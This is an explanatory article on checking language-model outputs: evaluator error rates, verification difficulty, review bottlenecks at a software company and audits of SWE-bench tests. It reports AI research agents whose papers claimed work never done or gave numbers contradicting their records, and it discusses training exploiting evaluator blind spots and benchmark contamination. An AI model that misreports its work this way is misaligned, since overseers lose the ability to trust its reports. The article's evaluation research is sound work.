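# Checking the outputs of language-model applications with unit tests, LLM judges, rubrics and reward models

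## What checking an output involves and when it is harder than producing one

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes text on request, such as an answer, a summary or code. Companies build applications on these models to reply to customers, draft documents and write software. A model's mistakes often read as smoothly as its correct work, so the builders of an application need a way to decide which outputs to use. An *evaluator* is anything that takes an output and returns a verdict or a score; research papers also call it a "verifier" or "grader". A person can be the evaluator, but a model writes far faster than a person reads. Human code review works, the software researcher Martin Monperrus points out, because author and reviewer keep a similar pace. Builders therefore automate much of the checking, mostly with unit tests, LLM judges, rubrics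 and reward models.

### One refund, four evaluators

Suppose an online shop has a model handle refund requests. A customer emails to say that a $40 kettle delivered twelve days ago is leaking, and asks for the money back. The shop refunds faulty goods in full within 30 days of delivery and offers store credit after that. The model uses the email and the order record to produce a decision (refund, $40) and a reply to the customer.

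A *unit test* is code that runs or inspects an output and returns pass or fail by a fixed rule. The shop can write tests to check that the decision is "refund", "store credit" or "refuse", that the amount does not exceed what the customer paid, and that the sum named in the reply equals the sum in the decision. Each test runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time. None of these tests would detect a curt reply, or one that promises free shipping on the next order, which the policy does not offer.

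An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade an output or choose the better of two. The shop gives it the email, the policy and the reply, and asks whether the reply promises anything beyond the policy. The judge can catch the promise of free shipping, but it can also miss it or flag a sentence that is fine. Its verdict may also change when someone rewords the prompt.

A *reward model* is a model trained, usually on human comparisons, to give an output a numerical score. Here staff would mark the reply they prefer in each of thousands of pairs, and training would adjust the reward model until the preferred replies tended to score higher. The score comes without an explanation. If staff leaned towards warm replies, a warm reply with the wrong amount may outscore a cool one with the right amount.

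A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for judging an output. The shop's rubric might give five points for the correct amount, five for promising nothing beyond the policy, two for stating the decision early and one for apologising about the leak. A test, an LLM judge or a person then has to apply the criteria. For example, a unit test can check the amount, an LLM judge can look for promises beyond the policy, and a member of staff can read a sample of outputs for tone. A team choosing between "a rubric or an LLM judge" is usually deciding whether to give the judge a rubric.

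### Where an evaluator sits

The shop can use these tools in four ways. Before release, it can run last year's emails through the current and new versions of the application and compare how many outputs pass. Once the application is in use, it can have the model write several replies to each email and send the one that scores highest, a method called *best-of-n*, where n is the number of replies. It can also place a check, called a *guardrail*, between the model and the customer to block an output, change it or escalate it to a member of staff. Finally, it can train the model on the verdicts so that more of its outputs pass.

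The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. A comparison of two versions averages over hundreds of emails, so scattered mistakes do little harm if they affect both versions equally. A guardrail's mistake affects one particular customer. Training repeats a judge's mistake across the model's outputs, because a judge that overrates long apologies will produce a model that writes them. Training and best-of-n also assume that verifying an answer is easier than generating one, which *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a paper on specifications that language models write, calls the working premise of both.

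### Two kinds of mistake

To test an evaluator, someone has to collect outputs whose quality is already known. The verdict treated as correct for this purpose is the *ground truth*, and it usually comes from experts. Three rates then describe the evaluator:

- the *true pass rate*, the share of good outputs that it passes;
- the *false pass rate*, the share of bad outputs that it passes;
- the *false fail rate*, the share of good outputs that it rejects, which equals one minus the true pass rate.

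Say the shop's staff go through 100 outputs and find 80 good and 20 bad. An evaluator with a true pass rate of 90% and a false pass rate of 30% sorts them like this:

| | Passes | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad outputs | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of the 78 outputs that pass, 72 (92%) are good, compared with 80% without the evaluator. But the evaluator also rejects eight good outputs, more than a third of its rejects.

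The chance that a passing output is good depends on the share of good outputs going in as well as on the evaluator. In this example, the evaluator passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, so a pass triples the odds that an output is good, from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1. If a weaker model gets only 20 of 100 outputs right, the same evaluator passes 18 good outputs and 24 bad ones, so only 43% of the outputs that pass are good.

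The mistakes also distort comparisons. The evaluator's overall pass rate of 78% sits close to the true 80%, but only because the eight good outputs it lost and the six bad ones it let in nearly cancel. If a new version of the application gets 90 outputs right instead of 80, the evaluator passes 81 good ones and 3 bad ones, 84 in all, and a real gain of ten points shows up as six. In general, if *p* is the share of good outputs, *t* the true pass rate and *f* the false pass rate, then

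measured pass rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*

so every real difference shrinks by the factor *t* − *f*, here 0.6. A builder who knows both rates can run the formula backwards and recover *p*. One who has never measured them can't tell a small improvement from a large one seen through a poor evaluator.

Human judgments used as ground truth can also be unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An automatic reviewer that agreed with one committee on three-quarters of the decisions would therefore do about as well as the other committee.

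### Wei's asymmetry of verification

How hard it is to get a good evaluator depends heavily on the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard it is to check an answer compared with finding one. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but moments to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the extreme example of recovering two 1000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible even though checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

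For other tasks, checking an output takes about as much work as producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Some outputs take longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet (Wei's example is eating only bison and broccoli) takes years, even though the diet can be proposed in one sentence.

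The refund example includes all three kinds of check. Confirming that the amount does not exceed the price is quicker than deciding the case. Confirming that a refund is the right decision takes about as much work as making the decision, because the checker also has to read the email, the order and the policy. The shop won't know for months, if ever, whether the reply kept the customer.

One of Wei's examples of easy checking is weaker than the others. Wei notes that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. But a working site must also keep private messages from leaking, and a layperson cannot check that by using the site, as they can check that photos load.

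For a builder, the most useful point in Wei's essay is that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition mathematics problem. A computer can check any submitted program if the test cases cover enough situations, as on the coding-practice site Leetcode. Sometimes preparation helps with only some of the answers. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but someone has to look up the obscure ones. The shop could have staff decide 200 old emails in advance. Checking the decision of this or any later version of the model on one of those emails would then only mean comparing two words.

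But an answer key for old emails does not cover new ones. It works well for comparison and training but does little for a guardrail, which has to rely on fixed rules or a judge instead. Somebody also has to write the key, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes this as generation from scratch, whereas applying a specification is judgment with the object in hand. Researchers on question answering had long known that reference lists of correct answers tend to be incomplete. The paper finds the same gaps when a language model writes the list, and follows their effect on the rewards used for training. Every acceptable answer missing from the list raises the false fail rate, and in training it teaches the model to avoid a correct answer.

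Wei names five properties that make a task easy to check in the sense that matters for training:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Solutions to the same problem are easy to rank from better to worse.

The shop's refund amount does well on most of these. The tone of the reply fails the first and probably the fourth.

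Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the five properties: the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei reasons that a model learns through many small adjustments, each of which needs a verdict, so it learns more when verdicts are fast and accurate. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the better ones. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, a task with all five properties.

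"Proportional" is figurative here, since verifiability has no unit of measurement. The evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have been easy to check and that AI has solved them, but he adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Because almost all the tasks in this record are checkable, they provide little evidence about how AI would have done on uncheckable ones. The law also covers only solvable tasks, and factoring shows how much that condition matters. Factoring fully has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, because a wrong guess at the primes gives no hint of how close it was.

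### Is checking easier in general?

Wei's grouping doesn't show which case is typical. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that evaluation is generally easier than generation. His example is a large body of code written by a model. People are bad at finding all the bugs in it, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, they can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

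*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, disputes the principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one. It traces the intuition to the P versus NP question in computer science. P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. But every problem in NP is quick to check by definition, so the belief amounts to saying that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*, which is a much weaker claim than the general principle.

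The post then gives an example where checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, since one that prints a single word will do. But no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt.

The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that in everyday life people review papers more easily than they write them, catch fraud with much less effort than it took to commit, and can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. The commenter argued that the halting example depends on borderline cases. If the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments. Whoever ordered the pile can avoid this problem by asking for a taller one, and can likewise reject any program that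 does not obviously halt.

In the terms used for the refund shop, sending back doubtful cases means accepting a high false fail rate in return for a low false pass rate. This makes sense when a staff member can handle each rejected output in a few minutes, but it makes less sense when nearly all the model's outputs are doubtful.

Another commenter in the thread replied that halting is hard to check because the checker must cope with *any* input, including one designed to deceive, and an adversary looks for cases that fool both the evaluator and the person behind it. This commenter added that reviewing a paper feels easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every error, and that if a missed error meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The first commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation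 only needs a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The first commenter agreed that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, but argued, much as Leike does, that a specific claim of a security hole is easy to confirm and that AI systems can supply such claims.

Another participant objected that confirming and fixing faults one at a time never establishes that none remain, which is what people want to know before they rely on an output. This objection seems right, and it bears directly on guardrails, which have to let outputs through as well as stop them. It matters more the harder a person or process searches for the evaluator's blind spots. A customer who wants an undeserved refund may search for them deliberately. Training and best-of-n sampling also search for them, though nobody intends harm, because both favour whatever scores well.

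Several commenters suggested making the producer supply evidence that is easier to check. If the author of a program must also supply a proof that it halts, the checker need only check the proof, and can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Similarly, a semiprime, the product of two primes, is easy to make and very hard to recognise from the number alone, but easy to check when the two primes are supplied. Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to verify that HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so most websites have users write in a simpler format such as Markdown. The shop can use both methods. It can limit the decision to three permitted values and require the model to state the delivery date and the policy clause it relied on. The checker then confirms the date and the clause instead of deciding the whole case again.

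In *my ai model delta compared to christiano*, John Wentworth tries to locate his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher. Wentworth suspects that most household goods are bad in ways their buyers never notice. For example, a desk and screen can hold the neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the two. A buyer can safely leave the easily verified properties of a product to somebody else, but those seldom include everything that matters. Critics in the comments answered that Wentworth had changed the subject from "verification is easier than generation" to "verification is easy", and that telling whether a chair is comfortable is still easier than building one.

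Both sides can be right, but Wentworth's version is more pressing for someone building an application. If checking a reply takes less effort than writing one, that is a reason to use a model, but it doesn't establish that the check catches enough errors for the reply to be sent.

When the checker is itself a language model, the quality of the check also depends on that model's skill. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives reasons to expect models to check facts better than they produce them. People find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it, and a model that answers "true" or "false" makes one choice among a few words, whereas a full answer takes many choices, each adding to the difficulty. On reasoning tasks, however, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models with strong answers remain weak at verifying them, and that training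 which improves the answers brings no matching improvement in verification. Training a model to verify its own work did improve its answers. A team that moves to a stronger model therefore has no guarantee that it will be better at checking its own answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) warns that teams which use an expensive frontier model as verifier by default may be wasting computing power on a job that a simpler model could do.

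### The chasm between checkable and open-ended tasks

Wei expects AI to develop a "jagged edge", far more capable on tasks that are easy to verify than on the rest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) believe this is happening. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they describe a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks" when discussing recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI automating AI research. Most attempts to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has advanced rapidly on such tasks, but they doubt that these results carry over to research as a whole.

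Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three also worked on. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. The agents had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, clear rejections, for reasons such as poorly chosen data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Grading a paper this way takes an expert days, which is why there were only two. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the two questions,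 with another company's model and software, had nearly all the same failures.

The agents in the experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. None of the AI reviews recommended acceptance, which was correct for these two papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Without testing the reviewers on good papers too, nobody can tell how often they would accept one.

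The study is a snapshot from the summer of 2026, so it does not show the trend that the word "growing" describes. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models. Members of the team call the findings tentative in a companion essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and acknowledge that they themselves are known for a particular position in the debate.

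In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished research direction and the conditions that a follow-up paper must meet. Those conditions served as a rubric for problems that have no reference answer. Nine agents wrote fifteen papers each, and none of the 135 met all its conditions. That is a strict standard, but 114 also failed a more basic integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. An evaluator without those records would have had little chance of catching these problems.

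An easy check does not guarantee progress either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents could measure the gain in performance by running experiments. After spending thousands of dollars on computing, the best attempts reached 15% of the gain from the human technique.

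## A software company that doubled its output and ran short of reviewers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a proposed code change that goes through review before someone merges it into the main code. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

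The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's capacity to review them grew much more slowly.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

He and colleagues used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. "Staggered" means that developers started in different months, so the comparison does not depend on a single date. A simple comparison of AI users with non-users would mislead because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. Comparing the whole company before and after June 2025 would count anything else that changed that summer as an effect of AI.

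Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 33 after taking up AI, a rise of 65%. Over the same period, colleagues whose habits stayed the same go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Dividing 1.65 by 1.10 gives 1.5, the part of the rise that the general trend does not explain. The full model does this for everyone at once:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's level + *β* × (1 if using AI that month, otherwise 0) + random variation

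*β* measures the effect of AI if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they adopted, which supports that assumption. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and a keen developer might start using AI and working harder in the same month. He et al. found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

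Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and accumulated use had increased that gain to about 50% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and it is unclear from the data how much of it was due to AI. The size of AI's effect is also uncertain, because two stricter statistical methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

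The review figures have weaker support than the output figures. The whole company started using automated review at about the same time, so there were no unaffected colleagues to compare with, and this section can only describe review before and after the change.

### What happened to the reviewing

The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and most of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments.

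These percentages hide a rise in the amount of human reviewing. Combined with the growth in volume, they give roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

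People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, an increase slightly larger than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Output doubled despite the shortage of reviewers because the company let changes pass with less human checking. The strain on reviewers still caused some delay. When He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge or closure. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer on them without asking for more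 rework. The labelled pull requests were not a random sample, though, and may have been more complicated.

Delays across the company peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit (a saved set of code changes) to merge. They then eased because the company began sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval, which left a smaller share waiting for human review. People did not review faster, and among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

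### Did worse code get through?

The available measures do not show a drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store of a project's code) within a week of merging an AI-authored change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busy with repairs. Some of the lost human review may never have caught much, because humans approved half of all pull requests without a comment even before the target.

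A steady merge rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it could easily miss a slower decline. The merge rate is the share of changes that reviewers pass, so it can stay level while both the code and the reviewing get worse. Suppose 90% of changes are good, and reviewers pass 95% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones. They then merge 89% of all changes. If only 80% of changes are good, and laxer reviewers pass 97% of the good ones and 57% of the bad ones, the merge rate is still 89%, but the number of bad changes merged rises from 3.5 to 11.4 per 100 submitted.

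Reverts avoid this problem because they happen after the merge, but someone has to notice the fault and undo the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues add that rising volume dilutes the share of reverts and that the AI label may favour safer changes. They also note that their measures miss undetected defects, service incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They had no access to the company's issue tracker. Output grew fastest in early 2026 and the data end in April, so slow-moving problems had little time to appear.

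No one reviewed the same changes both with and without a careful human reader, which would have shown how much the missing reviews mattered. The results also come from a single company where conditions for AI were close to ideal, with generous budgets and many new repositories. In its older repositories, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

### From more code to more software

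Merged changes are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan's summary, this extra activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

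Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the chain of production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, economists' standard formula for combining two inputs implies that if both start with equal weight and only AI effort grows, output can rise by at most about 26%.

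Review is one such human step, but so are deciding what to build and preparing a release, and the gap between commits and releases does not show how much each step contributes to it. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no rise in total use. Faster review would not increase use if people don't want more apps.

### What automated reviewers catch

Whether the company's shift to automated review was sensible depends on how good the automated reviewers were. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking AI agents to review 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request contained a bug that people had already confirmed, but the agents were not told about it. An agent succeeded if one of its five most serious findings matched the bug. A panel of three LLM judges decided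 whether a finding matched, and its decisions agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40.

Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, caught 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 and ten minutes per review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7%. The period that He and colleagues studied ended before Opus 5 came out, so the company's automated reviewers probably missed more bugs than the best agents do now.

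The test also compares agents with people. Half of its bugs came from comments that human reviewers made before merging, and half from faults that surfaced afterwards. Yang and colleagues report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, but this figure follows from how they built the test. The informative result is that the best agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. Adding these to the bugs that people caught gives the 82.1% reported for humans and the agent together. The test doesn't include bugs that nobody has ever found.

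Results were worse on 800 further pull requests from two large private repositories, with drops of up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set. In the open-source tests, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code. An author's explanation makes checking easier only if the reviewer tests it. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both stated what the condition was meant to do.

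Every pull request in the test contains a bug, so the results do not show how often an agent would object to sound code (its false fail rate). Records from real projects offer some hints. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. At least 85% of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Many of the AI suggestions may have been poor, but developers may also have ignored good ones, and models have improved since.

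Companies that sell review software describe the change more favourably. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 609 developers by one of them, Qodo. Qodo reported that 81% of those using AI review saw better quality, and that 80% of pull requests got no human comments once AI review was on. The second figure is almost the same as the 79% without a written human comment at He and colleagues' company. On its own, it shows that people commented less, but not whether their comments were still needed.

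Chowdhury and colleagues contrast this with their finding that GitHub pull requests reviewed only by bots merged 45% of the time, compared with 68% for those reviewed only by people. This does not establish that human review improves the odds of merging, because maintainers may spend their time on changes they already expect to merge.

### The people who still review

Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that their attention is stretched. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in the summer of 2026. Among those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% now found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. More respondents also said that their reviews were now less thorough than they wanted. One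 interviewee said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Most respondents thought AI had made their reviewing better and faster, but those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people with long review queues turn to AI, not that AI lengthens the queues. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that adopting a review tool is enough to clear the backlog. Respondents' favourite remedy, apart from AI tools, was having authors review their own changes before submitting them.

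Developers also say that they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving it. When doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, and 19.4% a human-authored one. Behaviour may not match these intentions. The paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no detectable effect on what they accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

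In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 GitHub pull requests written by AI agents. In repositories with both human and agent authors, people took part in reviewing about the same share of each group's pull requests, 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for humans. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on human work. Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review, whereas He and colleagues count it as human review, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

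### How far the case carries beyond code

The company's records suggest that careful human review became the bottleneck when AI made code easier to write, and that the company, under pressure to produce more, rationed review instead of limiting output. The records do not establish whether this was harmful or safe.

A shortage of reviewers could be more or less of a problem in applications other than code. Software companies were reviewing code and recording those reviews long before AI arrived, whereas the online shop with its refund emails would have to set up both practices. Compilers and unit tests also check code before a reviewer sees it, though a change that passes may still not deserve merging. The shop cannot unsend a reply that promises free shipping the way a software company can revert a bad merge. However, a member of staff can check a short reply against the policy in a minute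 or two, and so may keep up with a volume that would be too much for a code reviewer.

At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, a reviewer could usually ask the engineer who had submitted a change to explain it, although some engineers had not read what their tools wrote. When a model writes to customers directly, nobody submits the reply, so there is no author to answer for it or check it first.

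## Unit tests for coding agents, from SWE-bench to FrontierCode

Unit tests are the obvious substitute when people cannot review every change, since most software projects already have them. AI companies also use them to compare coding models, by running tests from real projects on code the models wrote. Since 2024, several groups have audited those tests problem by problem. Their findings are a good record of how often unit tests pass incorrect code or fail correct code, and why.

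### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of that record concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. It has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects, including 850 from Django, a toolkit for building websites (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each problem began as a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request containing a fix, known as the *gold patch*, and unit tests for it.

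A coding agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests. It submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and two groups of tests then decide whether the patch passes, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in. If they also pass with the agent's patch, the patch counts as resolving the issue.
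- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The patch has to pass every test in both groups. Suppose the refund shop's software wrongly gives store credit on day 30, the last day customers should get their money back. The developers fix this and add a test for day 30. They already have a test for day 45, when store credit is correct. If an agent's patch made the software refund everybody, it would pass the day-30 test but fail the day-45 test.

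SWE-bench rejects any patch that fails a test, so one bad test can reject every correct patch for a problem. Bad tests are likely because the developers wrote them to check a particular fix, and SWE-bench uses them to judge patches by an agent that has never seen that fix. One problem from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, concerned a function that ignored its `copy` setting. The test passed only if the new code issued a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on while discussing the pull request, but the issue did not mention a warning.

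In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers labelled each problem, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for issues that were too vague. Counting other faults as well, the screening removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500 of the rest and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

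GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of problems. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if the screening removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

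They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests depended on details of the developers' own fix, so many correct solutions would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% covers only problems that a strong model struggled with, which are more likely than others to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the full 500, since nobody audited the other 362. Even this minimum exceeds the 5–10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

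A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best models had scored 80.9%, so most further gains would have had to come from the 82 problems, on which a correct solution might fail.

These flaws remained after three developers had screened each problem. The screeners were not necessarily experts on the projects, and a hidden requirement is easy to miss when reading a test beside the fix it was written for. It is much easier to notice when a sensible patch fails. The later reviewers started from problems with a record of failures, which is probably one reason they found so much more.

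### When models have seen the answers

OpenAI's other complaint was *training contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's problems or solutions. SWE-bench is especially exposed to this because its issues, fixes and release notes are public, and companies train models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and the version of Django that had introduced it. A programmer who had read only the description would have had no reason to choose that name.

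To find out how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to vary its prompts. One LLM judge rated how much specific detail the responses contained. In cases with strong signs of contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix with its line numbers when given little more than the problem's identifier.

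The experiment shows that these models had seen some of the material. It doesn't measure how much this raised their scores, because a model that had memorized a fix might have found it anyway. The `edit_only` case is better evidence that memorization affected a score.

It also shows how contamination and strict tests make each other worse. If a test depends on a name that the task never states, a model that remembers the name will pass, and an equally capable model without that memory will fail. The first model therefore has a lower false fail rate, and the formula for the measured pass rate can correct a comparison between the two only if someone measures the error rates for each model separately.

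Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of such hidden names in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer tasks. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that the description did not state and an agent could not infer. Groups of tests compiled together failed in 80.6% of runs when they had a hidden dependency, while comparable groups without one failed in 48.4%. Harder tasks might also have more hidden names, so this comparison alone does not show that the hidden names caused the failures. But Ding also withheld one hidden name at a time from the reference solutions, which should pass, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests no longer compiled.

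Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking of agents much the same, though scores within individual projects shifted in favour of agents that did not reproduce the original names. Some faulty tests may therefore be acceptable if a team only wants to know which agent is best, but they make the measured success rates wrong.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

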